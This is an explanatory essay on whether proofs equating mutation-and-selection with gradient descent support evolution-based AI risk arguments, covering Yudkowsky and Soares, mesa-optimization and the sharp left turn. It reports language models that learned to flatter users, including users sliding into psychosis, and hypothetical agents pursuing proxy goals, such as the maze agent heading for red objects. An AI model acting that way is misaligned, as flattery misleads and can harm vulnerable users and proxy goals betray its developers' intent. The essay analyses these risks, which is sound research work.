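# What the mathematical equivalence of natural selection and gradient descent implies for AI risk arguments based on evolution

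## Natural selection, gradient descent and the argument that links them

In natural selection, inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Gradient descent is the procedure used to train nearly all modern AI. A computer repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a model, in the direction that most reduces the model's error. Both build complicated things out of small improvements, without anyone designing the parts.

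Some writers on AI risk draw conclusions about gradient descent, the method used to train AI, from natural selection. They point out that selection favoured reproduction, yet humans came to want many things besides offspring, such as sweet food and sex. An AI that developers train for one goal, they argue, might likewise come to pursue another. Critics reply that evolution and AI training differ too much for the inference to hold. Several proofs show that, under stated assumptions, random mutation followed by selection moves along the same gradient as AI training. Whether these proofs support the argument depends on which of its steps they apply to.

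### The two processes in miniature

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Suppose ten squirrels in a hundred have an inherited tendency to bury nuts, and each of them leaves 1.2 surviving offspring on average while every other squirrel leaves one. The next generation has 12 buriers and 90 others, so the buriers' share rises from 10 per cent to just under 12. After twenty generations at the same rates it is about 81 per cent, although no squirrel has learned anything or needed to know that winter is coming.

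The buriers have higher fitness than the rest. In modern biology, fitness usually means expected reproductive success, but in the proofs it is just a fixed score for each genome. Arguments about AI mostly use inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes, including the copies its relatives carry.

The smallest possible network can illustrate gradient descent. It has one adjustable number, called a weight, and multiplies its input by that weight. The developer wants an input of 2 to give an output of 6, but the weight starts at 1, so the output is 2. The error is the square of the difference between the two outputs, which is 16. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight rises. Here it is −16, so raising the weight lowers the error. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate,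 and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step moves the weight to 1.8 and reduces the error to 5.76. The second moves the weight to 2.28 and reduces the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the error is zero.

A large model has billions of weights, and the gradient has one entry for each. Calculating the gradient over all the training data at every step would take too much computing power, so developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a new small random sample at each step. The function that a process climbs or descends is called its objective. In AI training the objective is a loss or a reward, and in mathematical models of selection it is a fitness function.

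The toy network's training example, "2 gives 6", fits the rules "multiply by three" and "add four" equally well, so the training data doesn't favour either. The network learns to multiply because it cannot add, so an input of 5 will produce 15, where adding four would give 9. A process's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one of several solutions that score equally well in training. The choice shows only off-distribution, in situations unlike those in which training or selection took place.

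The same thing can happen with goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, where every door in the training mazes happens to be red. During training, "go to the door" and "go to red things" earn identical rewards. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

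### The argument from human evolution

Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that spread.
2. Humans came to want things that used to go with spreading genes, such as sweetness and sex, and did not come to want gene-spreading itself.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that produced this result.
4. So an AI that developers train for a goal may come to want something else.

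The best-known version of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument in the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", and expand on it in online resources.

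One of these, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, begins with squirrels. Ancestral squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived the winter slightly more often, and squirrels eventually evolved to hoard because they want to hoard. In principle, a squirrel could instead want only to pass on its genes, and bury nuts as part of a plan for doing so. But it would need a brain that understands winter, eating, mating and the links between them, and its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any such brain existed. Mutation could produce the instinct much more easily, so the instinct evolved first.

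The authors give the same explanation for taste. To make humans want nutrition for its own sake, selection would have had to find genes for a concept of health, more genes for knowledge of how a food's taste relates to its healthiness, and still more to make that knowledge shape preference. Linking the taste of sugar to an existing reward system was far simpler, and it worked because flavour correlated with nutrition, and nutrition with fitness, in the ancestral environment. The authors call the resulting desires "brittle proxies of proxies". These desires stopped matching fitness once people had the technology to satisfy them directly. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's clearest example, sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy.

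Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, like natural selection, favours whatever mechanism most easily produces better-scoring behaviour now, even if that builds an unintended drive into the machine. Their example is flattery. Training often rewarded language models for pleasing the user, and some models ended up with something like an impulse to flatter, which kept operating when the user was sliding into psychosis. They add that the training data do not distinguish "do what is genuinely helpful" from "do what makes the human say you are being helpful". This last point does not depend on the comparison with evolution, because the ambiguity is in the data whether or not a similar one ever arose in evolution.

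The book's conclusion is much stronger than the "may" in the fourth premise. By AI Frontiers' account, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers will almost certainly fail to give AIs drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside training. A single historical mismatch is not enough to support "almost certainly". Soares supplied part of the missing argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he said that deviations that look slight while an AI is small and dumb can become large once it is smarter. That claim about how growing capability affects a mismatch needs its own support.

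The argument is older than the book. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described evolution as a "base optimizer" that produced human brains, which are optimizers with objectives of their own, and Yudkowsky and Soares each restated the point in essays in 2022. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call evolution "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say they expect the comparison to fail under intense scrutiny. As an existence proof, human evolution shows that a search process can produce a mind whose goals differ from the search's own objective. This holds even if evolution doesn't closely resemble AI training, but a forecast about gradient descent based on evolution does require that resemblance.

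### The premise that mathematics can reach

The first premise is close to a definition, since a gene that selection favours is one that spreads through the population. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes a common, stronger wording, that evolution "optimized humans for" inclusive genetic fitness, which it calls a technically incorrect shorthand. It also says the usual statement of the second premise is misleading. The second premise is about what people want, so the evidence for or against it has to come from biology and psychology. Only the third premise compares two processes, so a theorem about those processes could matter only to that premise.

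*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* lays out the usual mapping between evolution and machine learning before criticising it. When developers train a program to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm, probably involving gradient descent, edits an inner algorithm that chooses moves based on the pixels. When the human brain evolved, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain's own workings were the inner one.

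Yudkowsky and Soares describe "the respect that produced this" in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, where they say that both processes "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". Each process plainly responds to what the organism or model does and not to its motives, and this needs no proof. Both also advance by small improvements from their current position, which the proofs make precise. But the squirrel story also assumes that the easiest mechanism to reach is a crude proxy. How easy a mechanism is to reach depends on what the process is changing and what it has to work with, so two processes can both advance by small improvements and still differ in which mechanisms they reach most easily.

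Yudkowsky and Soares know this and use it. They write that natural selection had to encode everything in a small genome, so it favoured simple solutions more strongly than gradient descent does. Genes that build real friends were a simple way to make animals that look like good friends. Gradient descent has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it need not take that shortcut. In *Human Values Are Contingent* they suggest a similar origin for empathy. Early humans could predict other humans by using their own brains as templates, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. A language model has no body and did not start with a humanlike brain that it could use as a template.

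The book uses the similarity between the two processes to argue that an AI's goals will drift from the training objective, and their differences to argue that the goals will not drift toward kindness. These arguments are consistent as long as the similarity is loose. A very tight equivalence would be a problem for the book, because if gradient descent found whatever selection finds, a suitable training environment might give an AI something like human friendship as well as something like a sweet tooth. The book can answer that even a second run of evolution, starting from about the jellyfish, would almost certainly turn out differently. But that answer also limits how much anyone can predict from the first run.

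### What "equivalent" can mean

People who cite the proofs often say that selection and gradient descent are "equivalent", but readers interpret the word in quite different ways. *Genes did misalignment first* reports a proof by Oly Sourbut as giving conditions under which "the same inputs will lead to the same outputs under both algorithms". This is the strongest reading of "equivalent", in which the two processes start from the same point, pass through the same states and finish in the same place. If it were true, every fact about where one process ends up, including facts about the goals it produces, would also hold for the other.

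A process that relies on random mutation cannot meet this standard. Suppose the weight in the one-weight network is still 1 and, instead of computing a gradient, we toss a coin to decide whether to raise or lower it by 0.1, keeping the change only if the error falls. Only raising the weight reduces the error, so the weight rises by 0.1 half the time and stays at 1 otherwise. Gradient descent raises it by 0.1 every time. Two runs of the coin-tossing procedure can also differ from each other.

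The coin-tosser and gradient descent can still agree on average. The coin-tosser's mean move is 0.05 upward, and gradient descent with a learning rate of about 0.003 would make the same move. This is a real mathematical relation, but an average over many runs may not describe any of them. If the error has two valleys, half the runs may settle in one and half in the other, and the average weight then lies on the ridge between them. Life on Earth is the result of one run, and the model that a company releases usually is too.

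A weaker sense of equivalence is identity in a limit, where two processes come to behave alike as some quantity shrinks to zero. Suppose the weight is 2.98 and the ideal value is 3. Gradient descent nudges the weight upward. The coin-tosser with jumps of 0.1 is stuck, because 3.08 and 2.88 both give a larger error than 2.98 does. If the jumps are reduced to 0.01, it can move again. As mutations get smaller, the region around the ideal value where the two processes differ shrinks, and in the limit it vanishes. Such a result alone doesn't establish how closely the processes match for mutations of a particular size, which depends on how quickly they converge.

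Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, claim both of the weaker relations separately. They study a single network whose weights all undergo small random changes, which are kept or rejected according to their effect on the error. In the limit of small mutations, a single run follows the gradient with added random noise. Averaging over independent runs removes the noise, leaving plain gradient descent. Sourbut's proof also assumes infinitesimally small mutations, so the gloss about same inputs and same outputs overstates what it shows.

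The loosest sense is that one general formula describes both processes. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change in a set of average parameter values as

Δθ = **M f** + **b** + ξ.

Here **f** is the force, typically the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The matrix **M**, called the metric, rescales and redirects the movement. The term **b** collects biases such as momentum, which carries earlier steps forward, and ξ is noise with an average of zero. For natural selection, **M** is the covariance matrix of the population's traits, which records how much each trait varies and which traits vary together, so a trait that does not vary cannot respond to selection, however steep the slope. For Newton's method, a classical optimization technique, **M** comes from the curvature of the objective. SGD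 and Adam, a variant of SGD that AI developers use widely, also fit the formula.

Frank calls this law "simply a notational partition of change" and says it is not an empirical hypothesis. He values it because it shows what different methods have in common and where they differ. But the shared formula is not enough to support the argument about AI goals. It also covers Bayesian updating and the Kalman filter, a routine for estimating a moving object's position from noisy readings, and nobody infers from human contraception that a Kalman filter will develop unintended goals. If the third premise holds, it holds because of what the formula's terms stand for in natural selection and gradient descent.

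### Goals and sudden gains in ability

Writers often combine two claims about AI that draw on human evolution. The one in the premises above is about goals. The other is that AI abilities may rise very quickly, as human abilities did by evolutionary standards.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect disaster, uses humans as evidence for two separate claims. In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not create a mind that pursues that function in new environments. His example is humans, who were selected for inclusive genetic fitness but don't pursue it. In item 15, he argues that fast capability gains seem likely and may break many safety properties at once, and he cites the burst of technology late in human history. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares combines the two claims in what he calls a "sharp left turn". He predicts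 that at some point a system will start to work well far outside its training, but its good behaviour will not carry over.

Either claim could be true without the other. An AI might acquire the wrong goal early but grow more capable at a steady pace, giving its developers years to notice. Or its abilities might leap ahead while its goals stay intact. The two claims also depend on different similarities between evolution and training. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes the speed claim as the view that evolution built brains that gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them, and that SGD will likewise build something inside an AI that outpaces SGD. This claim depends on the relative speed of an outer and an inner process, so a proof that mutation and gradient descent move in the same direction neither supports nor weakens it.

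### What a reference case would have to share

A prediction about the goals of AI systems based on some other process is only as reliable as the match between the two. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI, an optimist and a pessimist agree that a trained system's behavior in new situations depends on the optimizer, the situations it met in training, and the new situations themselves, so these are what have to match. The pessimist's example is that if you search for the shortest program that does a certain kind of sum correctly on numbers up to a googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros), the program you find will probably work on larger numbers too. If the search method or the task changes, there is no longer any basis for that confidence.

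A mathematical equivalence between natural selection and gradient descent applies to only one part of the optimizer, the rule for taking steps, and not to what the steps change. Natural selection changes a genome, which builds a brain that then learns for itself, whereas gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce the model's behavior.

The analogy also requires the two processes to give similar feedback. The dialogue's optimist argues that selection depended only on how many copies of a gene survived, so the drives that happened to produce copies could be almost anything. AI training can compare a model's output with billions of desired outputs, which leaves far less room for the drives to vary. The pessimist replies that developers then train the same models by reinforcement learning, and that a system optimized to seem good will seem good whether or not it is. Each is right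 about a different stage of training, and a reference case that fits one stage may be a poor guide to the other.

The argument also depends on the size of the jump from old situations to new ones. Humans went from foraging to supermarkets and contraceptives, and Soares expects AI systems to face a change at least as abrupt. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds no clear reason in it to expect such a clean division between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs too powerful to stop. If abilities grow gradually, developers encounter the new situations a few at a time and can retrain the systems as they go.

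Kraus adds that no engineer oversaw evolution, paused it to check its progress, introduced clever test cases or made changes, a difference that no formula for the step would capture. For reasons like this, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes breeding as the closer case, since a breeder chooses which traits to favour and can look at the animals before choosing again. But no breeder has produced a general intelligence, which is the outcome that worries Yudkowsky. He insists in *AGI Ruin* that human evolution is the only observed instance of an outer process producing one.

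## The proofs that small mutations and selection follow the gradient

In 2022 Oliver Sourbut modeled natural selection as only mutation and a contest between two individuals. He proved that when the mutations are small enough, the average step of this process points exactly along the gradient of fitness. Three other derivations reach similar results, one from the physics of particles and two from population genetics. How much these results matter to the argument about AI goals depends on how closely their update rules match SGD and how closely such simple processes match nature.

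### One parent, one copy, one mutant

In Sourbut's model, a genome is a list of N numbers, like the weights of a neural network, and a fixed fitness function gives each genome a score. Selection increases fitness and gradient descent decreases a loss, but changing the sign of the fitness function turns it into a loss. Sourbut says he means fitness in Darwin's older sense of being well suited to an environment. The model produces the number of descendants as an outcome rather than taking it as an input.

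One individual splits into a perfect copy of itself and a mutant, whose genome differs from the parent's by a small random change that is equally likely to point in any direction. The copy and the mutant then compete, and the winner becomes the next parent. The fitter the mutant is relative to the copy, the more likely it is to win, but a slightly less fit mutant sometimes wins by luck. If the copy wins, the genome stays the same and the contest starts again with a new mutant. Sourbut counts a step only when a mutant wins.

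If x is the parent's genome and f the fitness function, the probability that the next step is a particular mutation m is proportional to

(chance that m arises) × (chance that a mutant scoring f(x + m) beats a copy scoring f(x)).

Over a short enough distance, any smooth surface is almost a tilted plane. When mutations are that small, a mutant's advantage depends only on the mutation's length and on how steeply the surface rises in its direction (the directional derivative). If the gradient has length g, and the mutation has length e and lies at an angle θ to the gradient, the advantage is g·e·cos θ. This is largest for a mutation pointing straight uphill, zero for one pointing straight across the slope, and negative for one pointing downhill.

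Every mutation has a mirror image on the other side of the gradient. The two are equally likely to arise and, because they make the same angle with the gradient, equally likely to be selected. The parts of their steps perpendicular to the gradient therefore cancel in the average over all possible steps. Uphill mutations are selected more often than downhill ones, so the average step points along the gradient, although a single step can go in any direction, including downhill.

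### How long the direction takes to show

Suppose a genome has two parameters (N = 2), the gradient has length g = 5 and mutations have length e = 0.01. If selection is logistic, a mutant with an advantage of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). A mutant that moves straight uphill has an advantage of 0.05 and wins 51.25 per cent of its contests. One that moves straight downhill wins 48.75 per cent, and one that moves straight across the slope wins 50 per cent.

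If mutations could take only these four directions, 200 accepted steps would include on average 51.25 uphill and 48.75 downhill. The surplus of 2.5 uphill steps, each 0.01 long, moves the genome 0.025 uphill, or 0.000125 per accepted step. The average is the same if mutations can take any direction. With N parameters, on average only 1/N of a random mutation's squared length lies along the gradient, and the average accepted step moves the genome g·e²/(2N) along the gradient.

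A typical accepted step moves the genome about 0.007 up or down the gradient, more than fifty times this average progress. But progress grows in proportion to the number of accepted steps, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number. Progress therefore overtakes scatter after about 4N/(g·e)² accepted steps, which is 1,600N for these values of g and e. With two parameters that is 3,200 steps, when the expected progress and the typical scatter are both 0.4.

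With a million parameters and g and e unchanged, the average progress per accepted step falls to 0.00000000025. Progress overtakes scatter only after 1.6 billion accepted steps, or about 3.2 billion contests, because about half of all mutants lose. On a uniform slope, the genome would by then have moved about 0.4 uphill and about 400 in other directions. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.08 would cover the same 0.4 in one step, with no movement in other directions.

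As mutations shrink, the average direction converges to the gradient's, but a single lineage still strays as far over any given uphill distance. Halving e quadruples the number of steps needed to cover that distance, but progress still exceeds scatter only after the lineage has moved 0.4 uphill, because that threshold is 2/g and doesn't depend on e or N.

The growth in the number of steps depends on keeping the total length of a mutation fixed as the genome grows. If each parameter instead mutates by the same amount however large the genome is, the total length grows with the square root of N and the number of steps stays at 3,200. But with a million parameters, each mutation would be about 7 units long, and the calculation would work only if the fitness surface stayed almost straight over that distance.

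### What the theorem assumes

Sourbut lists six assumptions, says that none is wholly true of real natural selection, and discusses what happens without each one.

1. The fitness function stays fixed. In nature it changes with the environment and with other organisms. Sourbut compares this to self-play, in which an AI trains against versions of itself. Each step may still follow the gradient of the moment, but the whole path need not climb any single hill.
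2. The genome has a fixed length and can change by any amount, however small. DNA consists of discrete letters, so strictly it has no gradient. It has only differences in fitness between one sequence and another, which can serve as an approximation.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction. Without this symmetry the average step leans toward the directions in which mutations vary most, and Sourbut describes the result as a biased form of SGD.
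4. Mutations are infinitesimally small. A mutation of ordinary size compares fitness at two separate points, which only approximates the slope at one of them. It also ties the length of the step to the strength of selection and the amount of noise, whereas SGD need not link them.
5. The population has only one or two members. The proof extends to larger populations if each new mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one arises. The chance of winning a contest then becomes the chance of spreading to everyone, which biologists call fixation. Sourbut notes that real mutations don't wait their turn like this.
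6. Genes never mix, so each individual inherits from one parent only. Sexual reproduction breaks this assumption, and so do bacteria that pass genes to one another.

An example shows how much the third assumption matters. Suppose the gradient has a slope of 3 along the first parameter and 4 along the second, and mutations typically move the first parameter twice as far as the second. The first parameter's mutations then have four times the variance, so the two components of the average step are in the ratio 12 to 4 instead of 3 to 4. The step still goes uphill, but at about 35 degrees to the gradient. Whitelam and colleagues also show that, in their own model, each parameter's average movement is proportional to the variance of its mutations.

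In general, the gradient has to be multiplied by the mutation covariance matrix, which is **M** in Frank's formula. If mutations are biased in one direction on average, the genome will move that way even where the fitness surface is flat. Selection therefore follows the gradient exactly only in the unusual case where mutations have no average bias and vary equally in every direction.

### Many mutations at once

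Sourbut's second model drops the fifth and sixth assumptions. It allows a population of any size in which many mutations circulate at once and individuals mix their genes. Instead of a single parent, Sourbut follows the part of the genome that everyone shares, which is the original genome plus every mutation that has spread to the whole population. Mutations that have neither spread to everyone nor died out are "in flight".

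Between one date and the next, new mutations arise, some mutations carried by only part of the population spread to everyone, and others disappear. A mutation's chance of reaching everyone rises with its effect on fitness, just as a mutant's chance of winning the contest did in the first model. If the mutations are infinitesimal, their effects on fitness add up, so the presence of one does not change another's chance of reaching everyone. The mirror-image argument therefore applies to each mutation separately. If three mutations reach everyone between the two dates, the shared genome changes by the sum of three steps. Each step points along the gradient on average, so their sum does too.

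Mixing makes this possible by letting two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals end up in the same descendant, so both can spread to everyone. Without mixing, the mutations stay in separate lineages, and one lineage has to drive out the other.

In exchange, Sourbut assumes that mixing eventually reaches the whole population, which rules out a split into separate species. He also still assumes a fixed fitness function. When a trait's value depends on how many others have it, as with being male or female, a mutation can persist at an intermediate share forever. Adding up the effects of mutations is exact only in the limit, whereas in real genomes one mutation may be useful only alongside another.

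Sourbut considers this the most realistic of his models, although he only sketches its proof, while he gives a full proof for the first model. He still considers it far from real biology. He notes that it omits, among other things, within-lifetime learning, culture, mate choice and genes that spread at the expense of others in the same genome.

### A rule from the physics of particles

Whitelam and colleagues published their proof a year before Sourbut, who found it only while writing up his own. They use the Metropolis rule, which physicists have used since the 1950s to simulate particles. In each round, they add an independent random number to every weight of a neural network, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². If the loss does not rise, they keep the change. If it rises by ΔU, they keep the change with probability exp(−βΔU). The constant β is an inverse temperature,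 and a higher β makes selection stricter. A mutation that raises the loss by 0.05 has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving at β = 1 and less than a 1 per cent chance at β = 100.

To find out where the network goes, Whitelam and colleagues write an equation for the probability of finding it at each possible setting of its weights, and simplify the equation for small σ. Only the average movement and the spread of movements remain. The average movement comes entirely from the rejected mutations. If every mutation survived, they would average to zero. All the helpful ones do survive, but each harmful one fails with a probability of roughly β times the harm it does, so the survivors have a surplus in the downhill direction. Since about half of all mutations are harmful, a factor of one half appears in the result:

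dxᵢ/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∂U/∂xᵢ + ξᵢ(t).

Here xᵢ is one weight, ∂U/∂xᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to it, and t counts rounds. The first term is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The second term, ξᵢ, is white noise with variance σ², independent across weights and over time. If β is 1 and the variances of all N weights add up to e², the average step and the scatter match the worked example. Logistic and Metropolis selection are different rules, but they produce the same motion when mutations are small and selection is weak.

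Averaging over many runs removes the noise, but the average follows plain gradient descent only while the runs stay close together. The average position moves according to the average of the gradients at the runs' current positions. Once the runs have spread out over an uneven surface, this average gradient can differ from the gradient at their average position.

At zero temperature (infinite β), selection is strict, and the network keeps only mutations that do not raise the loss. It then moves downhill by an average of σ/√(2π) per round, however steep the slope. Whitelam and colleagues identify this with clipped gradient descent, a variant that controls the length of the step.

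In the million-parameter example, this rule would cover the distance of 0.4 in about 100,000 rounds, compared with 3.2 billion under logistic selection, and the network would drift about 2 units sideways instead of 400. Most of the 3.2 billion rounds are therefore due to weak selection, under which a mutant that moves straight uphill wins barely more than half its contests. Genome size still matters at zero temperature, because progress per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√N when the total mutation length is fixed.

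The temperature also affects where the process ends up. At zero temperature the network can get stuck in a valley that is not the deepest, as gradient descent can. At any higher temperature it never settles, and given enough time it crosses the ridges between valleys and visits every region, spending most of its time where the loss is low. So two processes that move alike on average at first can end in different places.

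Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated evolutionary algorithms, in which networks exchange information or change their structure, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Their simulations support the derivation when mutations are small enough.

### Two derivations from population genetics

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023), Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic start from the Gillespie–Orr mutational landscape, a model that biologists developed for organisms. It describes how a well-adapted population responds when its environment changes. Before the change, the population had the best genome within reach, so few available mutations improve on it even afterwards. The authors assume that each individual's fitness depends on a single copy of its genome, that selection is strong and that new mutations are rare. Each mutation then has time to spread through its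 own effect on fitness before the next one arises, as in Sourbut's extension of his first model to larger populations.

From this they define a class of algorithms that try random changes to a network, score each one separately and keep the best. They prove that, on the same small batch of training data, the best change found converges to the step SGD would take as the number of tries grows without limit and the maximum step size shrinks to zero. This is again because a smooth surface looks like a tilted plane from close up. The best point within a tiny distance lies in the direction of the gradient, and enough random tries will find a point arbitrarily close to it.

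This result is stronger than Sourbut's in one respect, because each step approaches the gradient step, not only the average. But it needs too many tries to be practical for a large network. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction falls within 30 degrees of the gradient. The formula gives one in six with two parameters and about one in 10³¹ with 100 parameters, and they agree that coming this close is unrealistic in any larger network.

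They suggest that large networks don't need such accuracy. SGD's steps on different small batches often point in very different directions, and many of them lead to a good solution, so a random search only has to land near one of these. This may well explain why random search can train a large network with few tries per step. Unlike the theorem, though, it doesn't show that the search takes the step SGD would take.

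*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) begins with a large population that reproduces asexually. In each generation, selection multiplies every genome's share of the population by its fitness, and mutation then spreads the genomes out slightly and evenly in all directions. Grimmer follows a small group of similar genomes in this population, with variance σ². In one generation, selection moves the group's average genome by σ² times the gradient of the logarithm of fitness, so the group's variance acts as the learning rate.

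Mutation adds an amount μ² to the variance every generation, so the group would soon become too spread out for the approximation to hold. Grimmer deals with this by dividing the group into narrower ones and following one of them at random. The random choice shifts the average genome, and this shift is how genetic drift, the effect of chance on which genes persist, enters the model. Its variance w² must equal the variance that the division removed:

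w² = μ² − (σ²ₙₑₓₜ − σ²ₙₒᵥᵥ).

Suppose the group's variance is 0.010 and mutation adds 0.001. Keeping the learning rate at 0.010 requires noise with a variance of 0.001. Cutting the rate to 0.008 raises the required noise variance to 0.003, because a narrower group could lie in more places within the original one. The rate cannot rise to 0.012, because mutation cannot add variation that fast.

Each generation in this model can also face its own random environment. The gradient then varies from generation to generation, much as it varies from batch to batch in SGD. Grimmer shows that SGD with the prescribed drift added faithfully simulates an asexual lineage. If the group varies more in some directions than in others, the same reasoning applies to many refinements of gradient descent, including approximations to Newton's method. Frank's general formula already included each of these methods,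 but Grimmer objects that it only classifies them and does not derive its noise term from genetic drift.

Adam does not qualify without changes, because its momentum keeps the weights moving even where the current gradient is zero, and a population cannot move steadily in one direction without selection. Grimmer has to alter Adam so that past gradients only amplify the response to the current one.

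The derivation also shows only that an evolving asexual population can be described as many noisy gradient climbers; nothing about the population makes SGD the method it uses. Grimmer calls the division into groups "bookkeeping" and allows almost any division that respects the noise formula. The same population history can be described as lineages that follow SGD, as lineages that follow an approximate Newton's method, or as lineages that only wander at random, with selection affecting only how many descendants each one leaves.

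Grimmer accepts the mathematics of Whitelam and colleagues, and says his own result has the same form as theirs when the learning rate is constant. He objects that they model physics. Heat jostles a particle, whereas genetic drift comes from drawing a small sample out of a larger population, so he thinks biologists should not model drift as heat. In their equation, a falling learning rate would also require the temperature or the mutation size to change on a schedule, which he considers ad hoc as biology. Whitelam and colleagues were explaining a way to train networks, so the origin of the rule doesn't matter for their purpose, but it does matter to anyone who cites their proof as evidence about organisms.

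### Noise, step size and splitting populations

The most detailed criticism of Sourbut's theorem comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who does not dispute that the average change follows the gradient but argues that the result should not be called an "equivalence". One objection, that almost any local search would pass the same test, is about the theorem's significance. The technical objection is that Sourbut's models differ from SGD in four ways.

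The first difference is that SGD's noise comes from its random samples, so it reflects patterns in the training data. If half the training examples push two weights up and the other half push both down, the gradient over all the data is zero, but on any small sample SGD moves the two weights up together or down together. In Sourbut's model, a mutation that raises one weight and lowers the other is as likely as one that raises both, and neither has an advantage, so the weights drift independently.

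Sourbut replied that a more detailed model, with a range of environments serving as the training data, would also produce such correlations. He acknowledged that he had not proved that the noise was equivalent, but thought the matter minor. The objection is still valid against the theorem he proved. The later proofs partly answer it, since Kucharavy and colleagues score mutations on the same batch that SGD uses and Grimmer includes random environments, although Grimmer has to add drift that ordinary SGD lacks.

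The noise differs in amount as well as pattern. SGD strays less over a given distance when it takes smaller steps, because the errors of more samples average out. Under logistic selection, smaller mutations bring no such improvement, as the worked example showed. Sourbut's view that the exact pattern is minor has some support. Kucharavy and colleagues cite research in which batch noise helped networks generalize but its precise distribution mattered little.

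Sourbut and nostalgebraist also disagree about step size. Sourbut's proof shows only that the average step gets no shorter as the gradient gets steeper, and he describes this as a learning rate that depends on the gradient. In SGD the learning rate is constant or follows a schedule, so nostalgebraist asked under what conditions the model's rate would be constant. Sourbut answered that developers already use many optimizers with different rules for step size, including Adam, and that he doubted the choice affected the conclusions people wanted to draw. But nostalgebraist argued that developers keep inventing optimizers because the differences matter, and that Adam and SGD can arrive at solutions with different characteristics.

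Sourbut could have answered the objection more directly. In the worked example, the average step is the gradient multiplied by e²/(2N), which is 0.000025 however steep the slope is. The multiplier is also constant under any selection rule where the chance of winning changes gradually around a tie, provided the mutations are small enough. The learning rate that Whitelam and colleagues derive for gentle selection is constant too. The objection therefore mostly fails in the limit that the theorem describes. It holds where selection is strict, as at zero temperature, because the length of the step then doesn't depend on the steepness of the slope.

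A more serious difficulty is that the agreement is exact only for infinitesimal steps, while much of SGD's practical success comes from working well with large ones. A gradient step of any size depends only on the slope at its starting point, but a contest between a copy and a mutant compares two points, so its outcome also depends on how the surface curves between them.

Gradient descent can take a step that selection would reject if it kept only improvements. In the one-weight network that should turn 2 into 6, the first step with a learning rate of 0.3 takes the weight from 1 to 5.8 and raises the error from 16 to about 31.

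Sourbut assumes infinitesimal mutations, and he argues that the approximation should be good because real mutations are small relative to the genome. His argument covers only biology. Developers choose step sizes for speed and results, and Kucharavy and colleagues cite studies in which large learning rates were critical to how well networks generalized. Whitelam and colleagues likewise say that with larger mutations their process can still learn but no longer follows gradient descent. The objection therefore still applies to the conditions under which developers actually train networks.

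Finally, nostalgebraist expects a population on a complicated fitness surface to split up, "something like dye spreading in water". If members climb toward different peaks, the average genome soon matches none of them, and the population resembles a collection of separate gradient-descent runs. Sourbut's second model avoids this only because he assumes that genes eventually mix throughout the population. He concedes that this rules out speciation by fiat, but considers speciation irrelevant to the comparison because a network in training does not split into several.

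The objection is correct about whole populations, but it barely weakens a claim about one line of descent. Each branch can still follow its local gradient, and Grimmer's derivation treats the population as a collection of lineages from the start. An argument from human evolution depends only on the branch that led to humans. However, Grimmer's lineages are asexual, and human ancestors interbred. Sourbut's second model, which he only sketched, is the closest of these models to their case.

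## What the proofs do and do not say about goals

Two agents can earn the same score in training and still have different goals. If moving from one agent to the other leaves the score unchanged, a process that follows the score's gradient doesn't favor either goal. So gradient descent and natural selection need not instill the same goals, even if they increase the same objective by moving in exactly the same direction.

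### Sweetness and nutrition

An invented agent with two parameters, a and b, shows how this happens. It values each food at

a × sweetness + b × nutrition

and eats whatever it values most. Every food in training is exactly as sweet as it is nutritious, so the agent's behavior there depends only on a + b. Suppose the score is highest when the sum is 10. A small increase in a then improves the score as much as the same increase in b, and the two components of the gradient are equal. Plain gradient ascent from (0, 0) raises both numbers at the same rate and stops at (5, 5).

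Now suppose mutation and selection train the same agent, and *a* has nine times as much mutation variance as *b*. A typical mutation then changes *a* three times as much as it changes *b*. The average step is the gradient with each component multiplied by its mutation variance, so *a* rises nine times as fast as *b*, and the average path reaches a sum of 10 at (9, 1).

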